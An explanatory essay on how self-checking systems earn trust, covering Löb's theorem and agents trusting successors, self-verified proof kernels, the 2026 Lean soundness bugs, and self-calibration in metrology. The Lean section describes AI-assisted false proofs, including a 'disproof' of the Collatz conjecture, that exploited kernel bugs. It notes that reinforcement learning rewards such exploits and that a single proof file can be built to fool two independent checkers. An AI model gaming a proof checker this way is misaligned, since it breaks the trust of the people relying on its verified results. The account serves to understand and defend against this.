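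The method still needs a trustworthy original theory. Weaver's proof that the machine will never find a false sentence of arithmetic assertible assumes that the original theory is sound. Consistency is not enough. If the original theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the new theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the machine would be permitted to do anything.

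Weaver also acknowledges that delegating actions is harder than using an assistant's theorems, because the machine must approve in advance every judgment its successor might make. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. The other is an endless chain in which each agent's standard is one level weaker than its successor's, starting from a level that has no definite value. The chain is consistent, but an ordinary whole number can be reduced by one only finitely many times, so the starting level must be larger than every ordinary number. Weaver describes the solution as nonstandard and thinks a standard one is unlikely unless somebody changes the problem.

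### Giving up knowledge of one's own beliefs

Löb's proof needs all three conditions, so another option is to drop one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists use to model agents.

In these logics, □ means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". Condition 3 then becomes *positive introspection*, meaning that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. The most common logic of belief includes both this and a rule that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that the two conflict if the agent can think about self-referring sentences. The agent believes that it does not believe contradictions, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

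Ahrenbach offers two logics without positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes a claim only if, as far as it can tell, it might know the claim. Line 2 of Löb's proof no longer works, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from believing that its own beliefs are consistent.

The drawback is that the agent is not always aware of what it believes. An agent that relies on proofs in PA cannot drop positive introspection (condition 3), because it is a fact about provability in PA. Ahrenbach's agents also still face an older paradox, which Richard Montague published in 1963. It concerns the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence." If the agent knew this sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it, which means that the sentence is true and that this argument proves it. But in both of Ahrenbach's logics, the agent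 knows everything the logic proves, so it does know the sentence. Because this argument doesn't use positive introspection, dropping that principle doesn't protect the agent's knowledge unless the logic also excludes such sentences, though it may protect the agent's beliefs.

### Confidence instead of proof

Löb's theorem concerns certainty, so an agent that only needs to be confident may avoid it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) models such confidence as a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities work like market prices, and the defining requirement is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

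A process that meets this requirement comes to trust its own later probabilities. On the assumption that it will later give a sentence a probability above 90 percent, it should now give that sentence a probability of about 90 percent or higher. The process also becomes confident that its underlying theory will not produce a contradiction within any length of time it can calculate in advance, but it remains less than certain that the theory will never produce one.

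The theorem on self-trust holds only in the long run, and it gives no useful limit on how long that takes. The known method of computing the probabilities is far too slow for practical use. The theorem also supports trust only in the same process run for longer. A successor with a different design would need a separate argument. So would any claim that a successor acts well, because the theorem is about beliefs.

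*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of actions. One agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance, and an agent's design tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones. The agents in the paper choose whatever they expect to give the best results, without needing proofs.

Demski and colleagues start with agents that choose a complete plan for every situation in advance. They assume that results depend only on an agent's outward behavior, not on how it thinks. A plan that includes self-modification can then never beat a plan that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent has no reason to change itself. The proof takes only a few lines, but the agent never has to trust a separate decision-maker, because a single calculation determines the whole plan. They acknowledge that this doesn't respect the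 Vingean principle.

More realistic agents make decisions one at a time, unsure what they will decide elsewhere, and they can get stuck making worse choices. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green button and a red one and cannot remember its first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it will choose red, although always choosing green would earn more. Such an agent might well want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues first prove that these agents tile by assuming that traps of this kind don't occur. They criticize their own result because the agent then trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good."

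## Can a proof checker be trusted to check itself?

A program that applies the rules of a theory such as PA can contain mistakes even if the theory does not. Many proof assistants limit this risk with a *proof kernel*, a small part of the program that is the only part that can accept a proof. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines long. The rest of the program can obtain a theorem only by having the kernel apply its basic rules, so a mistake elsewhere may block a valid proof but should not produce an invalid one.

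### A consistent logic and a correct program

Trusting a kernel means accepting both that its logic is consistent and that the program implements that logic correctly. Mario Carneiro, who has written several proof checkers, worries much more about the program. Logicians understand the standard theories well, but Carneiro (2019) argues in *Metamath Zero* that the case for trusting a compiler or an operating system is largely social: it has worked for many people, apart from the bugs they noticed and fixed.

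Older proof assistants in the HOL (higher-order logic) family had mistakes both in their rules and in the code that implemented them. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, gives examples in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). One early version had a faulty rule for introducing definitions, so even a perfect implementation of it would have been unsound. Other versions had good rules but mishandled the names of variables. For example, a function might take an input *x*, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also called *x* but has a different type. If a later step gives both the same type, the program has to rename one of them. Otherwise the function starts returning its input, and a true theorem may become a false one.

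If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving its own consistency. PA can still prove that a correct checker for PA accepts only statements that have proofs in PA. By Löb's theorem, it cannot conclude in general that those statements are true. But the proof is useful to someone who trusts PA and only doubts that the programmer wrote the checker correctly.

### HOL Light in HOL Light

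Harrison used HOL Light to check a proof about a detailed description of its own kernel. The proof interprets every expression of the logic as a mathematical object and shows that each rule leads only from truths to truths. A contradiction is not true under this interpretation, so the rules can't lead to one. HOL cannot prove this about all of HOL, so Harrison proved two closely related results instead.

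In one proof, Harrison removed HOL's axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many basic objects, from the logic under study. Without it, he could interpret the basic objects as a set with a single member. Every type built from that set is finite, so all the types fit inside one infinite set. Ordinary HOL has such a set, so it can prove that HOL without the axiom is consistent.

The other result keeps the axiom of infinity and adds a new axiom to the logic used for the proof. Full HOL has a type of numbers, a type of sets of numbers, a type of sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that there is a set large enough to hold them all, so the new axiom states that there is. Standard set theory proves this axiom, so few mathematicians would object to it.

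Harrison defends these changes by arguing that nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and that such a bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. A proof about the slightly weaker logic therefore covers most of the mistakes that programmers had made.

Harrison's proof had gaps. He translated the kernel's code into HOL by hand, left out the rules for making definitions, and could not represent some features of OCaml, the language the kernel was written in. One of these features let a program alter a piece of text after creating it. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that a user could exploit this to change what a finished theorem stated. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended the proof to cover definitions and a kernel written in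 CakeML, a language with an exact mathematical definition. Hales credits this line of work with fixing the problem of altered text.

### Could a bug prove its own absence?

Carneiro (2019), in *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, raises an objection to all such projects. If a checker has a bug, someone may be able to use it to prove that the checker has no bugs. When checker A accepts a proof that checker B is correct, people still have to trust A, "even if A = B".

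Carneiro nevertheless thinks that self-verification gives much greater assurance than no verification. An incorrect checker passes only if its bug affects the proof of its own correctness. Most bugs would stop the people writing that proof, because they could not complete a step about the faulty code.

Harrison gives two reasons to trust HOL Light's proof that its own kernel is correct. First, it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere appeared in this proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design and probably different bugs. By 2014, researchers had also translated the correctness proof into HOL Zero and HOL4 and rechecked it there. Hales concluded that the "dangers of self-justification" were now minimal.

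The argument from coincidence depends on nobody looking for the bug. In slides for a 2006 talk, Harrison summarized a "robust view" that bugs in provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That view was reasonable when nearly everyone who wrote a formal proof was trying to get it right.

### A tower, a compiler and a tiny verifier

Jared Davis's Milawa, which Carneiro describes, builds a powerful proof checker in stages. The first checker is simple enough for a person to inspect. It checks a proof that a more powerful checker is correct, that checker does the same for the next, and so on. After roughly a dozen more stages, the checker is practical enough to check a proof that the first one is correct. That last proof is open to Carneiro's objection, because every later checker depends on the first. The better reason to trust Milawa is that people can read the first checker.

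Milawa runs on Lisp, so its users also had to trust a Lisp system. Magnus Myreen and Davis removed much of the need for that trust by verifying Jitawa, a Lisp system that can run Milawa, in HOL4. The lecture slides *HOL Light* list Milawa among the provers that researchers had verified "right down to machine code".

CakeML is a compiler for a version of ML, the family of languages in which programmers usually write HOL systems. By 2014, its developers had written the compiler in the logic of HOL4, proved it correct there, and made it compile itself inside the logic. The resulting binary therefore has a HOL4 theorem showing that it is a correct translation, which an ordinary self-hosting compiler lacks. The developers also wrote Candle, a kernel for a variant of HOL Light, in CakeML.

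If Candle could check CakeML's correctness proof, the system would certify itself. When Carneiro compared these projects, Candle could not do this because the proof used many techniques it did not support. The proof also took about 14 hours to run. Carneiro argued that such an argument can be strengthened only by making its trusted part smaller, since people eventually have to inspect something.

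Carneiro applies this advice in his own project, Metamath Zero, which aims to produce a small verifier that can check a proof about its own binary. People would have to trust the binary and the statement of the correctness theorem, but not the compiler or the proof. The statement has to describe the processor, so Carneiro included only the instructions such a program needs. There are about 25 kinds, and the description takes 1,095 lines.

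Under the theorem, the verifier always stops, and if it reports success, every theorem in the file has a proof. A verifier that rejected everything would satisfy this too, so users must also see it accept real theorems. When Carneiro wrote these papers, the specification was complete, but the proof about the verifier was not.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) describes a second checker for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The checker is itself written in Lean, so Lean can check proofs about it. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official C++ kernel but can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The attempt to verify it exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. The largest gap in the theory concerned *inductive types*, which Lean uses to define numbers, lists, trees and most other data.

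| Project | Seed | Step | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL in HOL | HOL Light's 400-line kernel | The kernel checks a proof about a description of itself | The match between description and code, OCaml, the hardware |
| Milawa with Jitawa | A checker that a person can read | Each checker checks a proof about the next | The first checker, HOL4, the processor model, the hardware |
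| CakeML and Candle | HOL4 | HOL4 checks proofs about the compiler and the new kernel | HOL4, the processor model, the hardware |
| Metamath Zero, when complete | A small verifier binary | The verifier checks a proof about its own binary | The binary, PA, the theorem's statement, Linux, the hardware |
| Lean4Lean, so far | Lean's official kernel | Lean checks proofs about a checker written in Lean | The unproved parts, Lean's compiler and supporting code, the hardware |

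### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In a June presentation, Lean (2026) promoted a different safeguard: "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone." Events that summer tested this idea.

On July 22, Lean released a fix for the first kernel bug of the summer, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious *metaprogram*, code that runs while Lean processes a file, could make the kernel accept a contradiction and therefore any theorem. The bug looked minor because the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug also did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs whose authors might be dishonest. Comparator takes the finished proof out of a sandbox and checks it separately.

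Three days later, Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers behind CakeML and Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

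On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that type instead. If the original definition contained a parameter that its data never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it, so someone could put a malformed expression there. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but a metaprogram can send a definition directly to the kernel.

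Nanoda did check the missing parameter, but it had an unrelated bug in handling *projections*, expressions that pick one field out of a record. It did not verify that the record was of the right kind. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains that the malformed expression in the Collatz proof applied a projection for one kind of record to a record of another kind. The official kernel did not check this expression, and nanoda checked it but accepted it because of the projection bug.

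Nanoda's developers had fixed the projection bug a week before the report about Lean, so only an older version accepted the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

The Lean project acknowledged that the bug could be exploited even against people who used comparator. Lean4Lean had the bug too, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. The mistake was in the area that Lean4Lean's theory had not yet covered.

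### More bugs in August and September

The Collatz case led to a closer inspection of the kernel. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve kernel changes. They classify five as fixes for soundness problems, including the July ones, and two of the five had affected users of comparator. Most of the others tightened checks without fixing a known soundness problem.

On August 21, Lean released fixes for more serious problems. One was a bug in how the kernel recognizes propositions, and nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited it. OpenAI's internal models generated another exploit of the same bug. Lean's developers believed Lean4Lean was not affected.

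Another bug came from a shortcut for remembering which expressions are equal. The kernel's equality test is conservative and sometimes misses that two expressions are equal. It might confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, but not that *a* equals *c*. The shortcut combined the first two results to conclude that *a* equals *c*, so the kernel's answer depended on what it had already checked. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used internal models to find the problem and reported it. An OpenAI agent then used the bug to produce two different false proofs, both of which Nanoda rejected.

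Two further faults were in code that the kernel relies on. Lean's supporting code counts how many times a program is using each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could make this count overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and potentially derive a contradiction. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, could also give wrong results in rare cases. As with lean-zip, a proof that assumed these components were correct would have ruled out neither problem.

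In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short, invalid proof that Lean marked as correct. The security company found the bug, which was in a basic function for extracting part of a text, while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. The company stressed that the bug was not in the kernel. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of the next version.

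### Two checkers against a search

A second checker is very useful against honest mistakes. If each checker accepts one faulty proof in 10,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will accept only about one in 100 million. (Failures of separately written programs are often related, which makes the real figure worse.)

The multiplication does not apply to someone searching for a proof that both checkers accept. The searcher can look for a bug in each checker separately and then try to write a single file that exploits both, so the work of finding the bugs adds up instead of multiplying. Combining the bugs may be difficult, and nanoda did reject some of the August exploits. But the Collatz bug was easy to combine with another, because the official kernel ignored whatever was in the unused parameter. The writer of the file could fill it with any expression that the other checker would wrongly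 accept.

The attacker also has more of an advantage here than in diverse double-compiling, where the defender chooses the second compiler after the attacker has acted. Someone who writes a false proof can test it against every published checker before showing it to anyone. Defenders regain some of the advantage by keeping the proof and rechecking it with newer kernels or ones the writer did not have.

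An AI system trained to write proofs performs this kind of search, even if no one intends to cheat. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward is for proofs that Lean accepts, a false proof that exploits a bug earns as much as a real one. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening" (Openwall, 2026).

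Kumar's proof was a demonstration by someone who had found a bug, not a deception by a model. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 post by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, notes that Kumar also used the proof to help launch a company that relies on Candle. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers found all the bugs they reported by looking for them, or whether models found some while trying to earn rewards in training.

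### More kernels or a smaller one?

Lean's developers responded by promising more testing and more independent checkers. According to the postmortem, checking with a second kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but only if people keep both kernels up to date.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests checkers on proofs that they should accept and proofs that they should reject. In late November 2026, it listed 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs, up from 49 in an earlier version. The Collatz exploit is now one of the tests. The results on the invalid proofs were:

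| Result | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Rejected all 97 | 15, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean |
| Accepted none, but did not finish or attempt some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

One of the nine checkers still accepted the Collatz exploit. The fastest checker took about a minute of computing time to check Mathlib, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, so running several checkers need not add much computing time.

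Fewer than 36 of the checkers are independent, because some entries are versions of the same program for different platforms, and programmers often start from existing code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for example, describes a modified copy of nanoda. The tests also mostly cover mistakes people have already thought of, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker would reject a new kind of exploit.

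Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, discussed kernel size in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and Paulson conceded that someone might find a monstrous new one tomorrow. Still, the title's question is a good one to ask about Lean. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4's developers added nested types, built-in projections and fast arithmetic with large numbers to the kernel, mainly for performance, and several of the 2026 bugs were in these features.

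Breitner's lean-inductive-models could reduce dependence on the complicated parts of Lean's kernel by translating inductive types into simpler forms that a simpler kernel could check. Similarly, the seL4 team checked GCC's output instead of trusting GCC. Breitner's tool rejected both false proofs that the OpenAI agent had built from the equality bug.

Proving any of these kernels correct also requires an exact statement of Lean's rules. Thomas complains that parts of Lean's logic still amount to "whatever the kernel accepts". The Arena includes about 30 borderline cases with no official right answer, and the checkers disagree on many of them. Its organizers don't know of any way to exploit these cases, but no checker can be proved correct on them until the rules are decided.

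Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs, but they have bet $256 on whether one will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and people take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Max thinks this will happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas thinks exploits are brittle and Lean gives people many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, writing the malformed Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas is more worried about exploits inside very large proofs, because people can audit a short file by hand but a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

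## How do instruments become more accurate than the tools that made them?

Unlike a proof, which is either valid or invalid, every measurement is wrong by some amount. A laboratory usually estimates this error by comparing its instrument with a more accurate one, which has itself been compared with one more accurate still. Modern instruments descend from those of 1800 but are far more accurate, so such comparisons can't be the only source of accuracy. If they were, no instrument could be better than the best one that already existed.

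### The calibration chain

A *calibration* compares an instrument with a standard and records both the difference and the uncertainty of the comparison. A measurement result is *traceable* if a documented, unbroken series of calibrations links it to a stated reference, with each calibration "contributing to the measurement uncertainty". NIST takes this definition from the international vocabulary of measurement. Possolo, Bruce and Watters stress in *Metrological Traceability* that only results are traceable, not instruments or laboratories, so sending a gauge to NIST once does not make everything measured with it traceable.

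Suppose a factory uses a steel block as a standard of length. The national laboratory knows the length of its own block with an uncertainty of 10 nanometres. A regional laboratory compares its block with that one, which adds 20, and the factory's comparison adds another 50. These are *standard uncertainties*, roughly the typical size of an error. If the errors are independent, they combine "in quadrature", meaning that one adds their squares and takes the square root:

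√(10² + 20² + 50²) = √3000 ≈ 55 nanometres

The total is less than the plain sum of 80 because independent errors often partly cancel. If the errors had a common cause, such as three thermometers that all read too low and so lead to a wrong estimate of how much the steel has expanded, the total could be as much as 80.

Squares are never negative, so another link can only increase the total. A chain like this therefore loses accuracy at each step, but slowly. A hundred independent links of equal quality give only ten times the uncertainty of one, and a slightly inaccurate length is still useful. Other properties are lost entirely after a single failure, such as a compiler's freedom from back doors. If each step has a 1 percent chance of destroying such a property, it will probably be gone after a hundred steps.

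The largest term also matters far more than the others. Even a perfect national standard would reduce the factory's total uncertainty only from 55 nanometres to 54, while halving the factory's own contribution would reduce the total to 34.

A calibration chain is useful because people know roughly how much accuracy they have lost along it. An uncertainty of 55 nanometres is acceptable for a part that must be accurate to within 1,000 nanometres, but too large for one that must be accurate to within 20. Traceability doesn't establish that a measurement is accurate enough for its purpose, and Possolo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out mistakes either. Instruments also wear and drift, so their owners have them recalibrated to stop errors from accumulating indefinitely.

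### Three plates

A machinist can make a flat metal plate by comparing it with a flatter one and scraping off the high spots. Whoever made the first flat plate had no flatter one to compare it with. In 1840, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted the solution of making three plates together.

The machinist spreads a thin layer of dye on one plate, presses a second against it, and scrapes the second wherever it picked up dye. After enough rounds the two plates touch all over, but they may not be flat, because one can be slightly hollow and the other domed to match. Checking both against a third plate reveals this. If the third plate fits the hollow one, it must be domed, so it will touch the other domed plate only in the middle.

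Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three plates' centers above a flat surface, with negative numbers for hollow plates. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero. If all three pairs fit, then *a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0. The first two equations make *b* and *c* equal, and the third then makes them both zero, so *a* is zero as well.

The sums also reveal each plate's error before the plates fit. Suppose that *a* + *b* = 30, *a* + *c* = 50 and *b* + *c* = 40, in any small unit. Then:

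- *a* = (30 + 50 − 40) / 2 = 20
- *b* = (30 + 40 − 50) / 2 = 10
- *c* = (50 + 40 − 30) / 2 = 30

The calculation works even though none of these plates is flat. As in diverse double-compiling, comparing imperfect things gave information that none of them could give alone. If each comparison has an independent uncertainty *u*, each answer has an uncertainty of about 0.87*u*, however bad the plates are. The machinist can keep scraping until the remaining errors are too small for the dye to show, so the sensitivity of the comparison limits how flat the plates can get.

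### What three plates can miss

A real plate has a height at every point, and turning it face down reverses it from left to right. Wyant's *Absolute Testing* gives the equations for glass flats, which opticians compare by shining light between them. Comparing flats *A* and *B* at the point (*x*, *y*) gives *A*'s height at (*x*, *y*) plus *B*'s height at (−*x*, *y*). The simple formulas work along the center line, where *x* is zero. Elsewhere, the left side of one flat faces the right side of the other, and the three comparisons are not enough to determine each flat's height.

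Three plates can all have the same twist, with two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low. When one plate lies face down on another, high corners meet low corners, so every pair fits perfectly. If the machinist then turns one plate by 90 degrees, high corners meet high corners and the mismatch is twice the twist.

Wyant adds a fourth measurement with one flat turned by 180 degrees, which gives the exact shape along a second line at right angles to the first. A twist has zero height along both lines, so finding it requires turning the flat by a different angle. Even repeated quarter turns would miss a pattern that looks the same after each turn.

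*Three-Flat Test Solutions based on Simple Mirror Symmetry* (Griesmann, 2006) simplifies the calculation by splitting each surface into a part that is symmetric about the center line and an antisymmetric part, where a bump on the left matches a dip on the right. The comparisons give sums of the symmetric parts, as in the example with 30, 50 and 40, but only differences of the antisymmetric parts, such as *a* − *b*. Differences can't fix the individual values, because adding the same amount to all three plates leaves every difference unchanged. Rotation helps because it can turn some of the differences into sums.

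### Turning the instrument around

The same idea works for many other instruments. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys methods for measuring the shape and size of parts accurately without an externally calibrated object. Many are *reversals*, in which someone turns the part or the instrument around so that the error from one changes sign and the error from the other stays the same.

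A spirit level is the simplest case. Suppose a level on a table reads 5, then reads −1 when someone turns it end for end. The first reading is the level's own error plus the table's slope, and the second is the same error minus the slope. Half the difference between the readings is the slope, 3, and half their sum is the error, 2. Averaging a thousand readings without turning the level would remove random errors but not this fixed one.

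Geometry can also supply the missing equation. The four corners of a flat four-sided block add up to exactly 360 degrees. Suppose a machinist compares each corner with the same imperfect right angle and finds differences of 1, −2, 4 and 1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The differences add up to 4 arcseconds, so four times the imperfect angle is 4 arcseconds less than 360 degrees, and the angle itself is 1 arcsecond less than 90 degrees. Adding each difference to this angle gives the four corners.

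In Wyant's example of a real curved mirror, a single measurement put the difference between the mirror's highest and lowest points at 0.121 wavelengths of light. Combining three measurements to separate out the instrument's errors reduced the figure to 0.081. The instrument's reference had an error of 0.084, so the test measured a mirror about as good as the reference.

*Reversals and error separation*, ASPE's description of a course for engineers, lists similar methods for straightness, squareness and scales, and notes that most need only simple algebra. The methods all require the errors to stay the same when the parts are moved. A thin plate that sags differently when turned over would spoil the result. But this condition is easier to test than the accuracy of a reference, because the engineer can put everything back and see whether the first reading returns.

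### A kilogram that was right by definition

A balance measures the difference between two masses, so a set of weights has the same problem as the twisted plates. Turning a weight around doesn't solve it, because the weight's mass doesn't change sign.

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept in a vault near Paris. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) describes how countries received copies, which BIPM compared with the prototype or its official copies at long intervals. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) points out that the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, with no uncertainty. If someone had filed metal off the prototype, its mass would still have been one kilogram, and the mass of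 every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have increased.

By the third round of comparisons (1988 to 1992), six of the seven copies that BIPM tracked most closely had gained mass relative to the prototype, most by about 50 micrograms, or 50 parts in a billion. The copies might have gained mass, the prototype might have lost it, or both. Weighing the prototype and copies against each other could not distinguish these cases, because each would produce the same differences.

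The six copies had the same alloy, storage and cleaning methods, so they could have changed together. Their disagreement with the single prototype therefore doesn't prove that the prototype had lost mass, an idea that dates from 1939. The prototype's history was also slightly different, since it had an extra glass cover and spent its early storage in a partial vacuum. Its makers had chosen it because it matched an older platinum kilogram exactly. According to Davis, measurements in 1939 indicated that the older kilogram had lost about 430 micrograms in 58 years.

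The BIPM took the prototype out again in 2014. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that its differences from the official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous comparison. The divergence had apparently stopped, but no one had established what caused it.

### Worn standards

The 2014 weighings also exposed an error in the working standards that BIPM used instead of the prototype for routine calibrations. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that each had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms since 1992. The most heavily used had lost the most, probably through wear. BIPM had noticed the standards drifting apart, but not their shared loss, because the prototype was locked away. As a result, BIPM's unit of mass was off by 35 micrograms.

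When a mass standard wears but keeps its old certified value, objects compared with it seem heavier than they are. This may explain much of the 45 micrograms that the US national kilogram appeared to have gained between 1999 and 2010, when NIST sent it to BIPM. NIST had regularly checked it against two other kilograms, but the results had varied by no more than 4 micrograms. Kubarych and Abbott attributed this small variation to all three gaining mass at similar rates, and advised high-precision laboratories to have their standards recalibrated.

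They wrote before BIPM had announced its own error. *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, from Germany's measurement institute, PTB, gives corrections for this error that grow steadily from about 4 micrograms for calibrations in 2003 to 35 in 2013. That suggests a correction of about 26 micrograms for 2010, so BIPM's error probably accounts for more than half of the American kilogram's apparent gain of 45 micrograms. This would partly explain why NIST's check had missed the gain.

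Because the chain was documented, people could repair some of the damage. CIPM (2015), the international committee that supervises BIPM, recorded that BIPM would update the certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013 for one-kilogram standards. Stock (2021) explains in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* that BIPM also changed how it uses its working standards. Six are now for routine work, three are used once a year, and three are used once every five years. If handling wears down the standards used most often, a balance should be able to detect the difference in mass between them and the others.

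### Replacing the prototype

The lasting solution was to stop defining the kilogram by an object. The Planck constant is a fixed quantity in quantum physics whose unit includes the kilogram. Laboratories first measured it as accurately as they could using masses traceable to the prototype. On 20 May 2019, a revision of the International System of Units fixed its value at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and the kilogram became whatever mass is consistent with that number. BIPM's *Note on the impact of the redefinition of the kilogram* explains that the prototype's mass, previously exact by definition, was initially still one kilogram but now had an uncertainty of 10 micrograms.

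A laboratory can now produce a kilogram in two main ways. A *Kibble balance* compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that physicists can relate to the Planck constant. The other method uses a nearly perfect silicon sphere. Researchers calculate its number of atoms from its volume and the spacing of the atoms, then add up their masses. These methods have very different sources of error, so a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake that comparing metal cylinders could not.

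*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest test. Six institutes used Kibble balances, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. Each institute assigned masses to its own weights and sent them to BIPM, which compared them all. The reference weight at BIPM had to be stable during the test but did not have to be accurate.

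The results passed the test for consistency. The researchers squared each institute's deviation from the average, divided it by the square of the institute's uncertainty, and added the quotients. The total was 5.5, well below the cutoff of 16.9, which random errors alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time.

Canada's institute and PTB disagreed by 50 micrograms in the previous comparison, far more than their uncertainties would normally allow. PTB has since found that its analysis of X-ray data underestimated the oxygen on the surface of its spheres. Correcting this added about 14 micrograms to the calculated mass of the surface layers, and the disagreement is now 28 micrograms. In the old system, nobody could have found an equivalent error in the prototype.

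Two details weaken the result a little. China's institute measured one of its two weights as 163 micrograms heavier than BIPM did and the other as 32 micrograms lighter, though the two differences should have been about the same. Nobody could explain this, so the institute agreed to withdraw the first weight before the final calculation. The silicon measurements are also not fully independent. Taiwan's team took most of the data on its sphere from PTB and made only the surface measurements itself, so an error in PTB's data could affect both results. Under the rules, Taiwan's result did not count toward the average anyway, because Taiwan is not a full member of the international system.

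Institutes do not yet supply their own independent kilograms to customers. In CCM's *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023), the international committee for mass noted that the first two comparisons had not met its conditions for agreement. For now, everyone uses a *consensus value*, which BIPM updates after each comparison and expresses as the mass of the old prototype. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, give its history:

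| In use from | Mass of the prototype | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 micrograms |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 micrograms | 20 micrograms |

The average of the three comparisons was 14.9 micrograms below one kilogram. The committee limited the change to 5 micrograms because it wants the value to stay stable while the experiments are still improving. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2026) tells laboratories to reduce their mass values by 5 micrograms if they used the previous value.

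The whole adjustment is smaller than its uncertainty, so these figures don't show that the prototype has been losing mass since 2019. They also can't show what happened before 1992, because nobody had compared the prototype with the Planck constant that accurately by then.

### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

The people who redefined the kilogram could rely on good clocks, rulers and electrical standards, but the first makers of thermometers had no trusted measure of temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how they could have known whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Testing this means comparing mercury's volume with its temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer, and the same question arises about the substance inside that thermometer.

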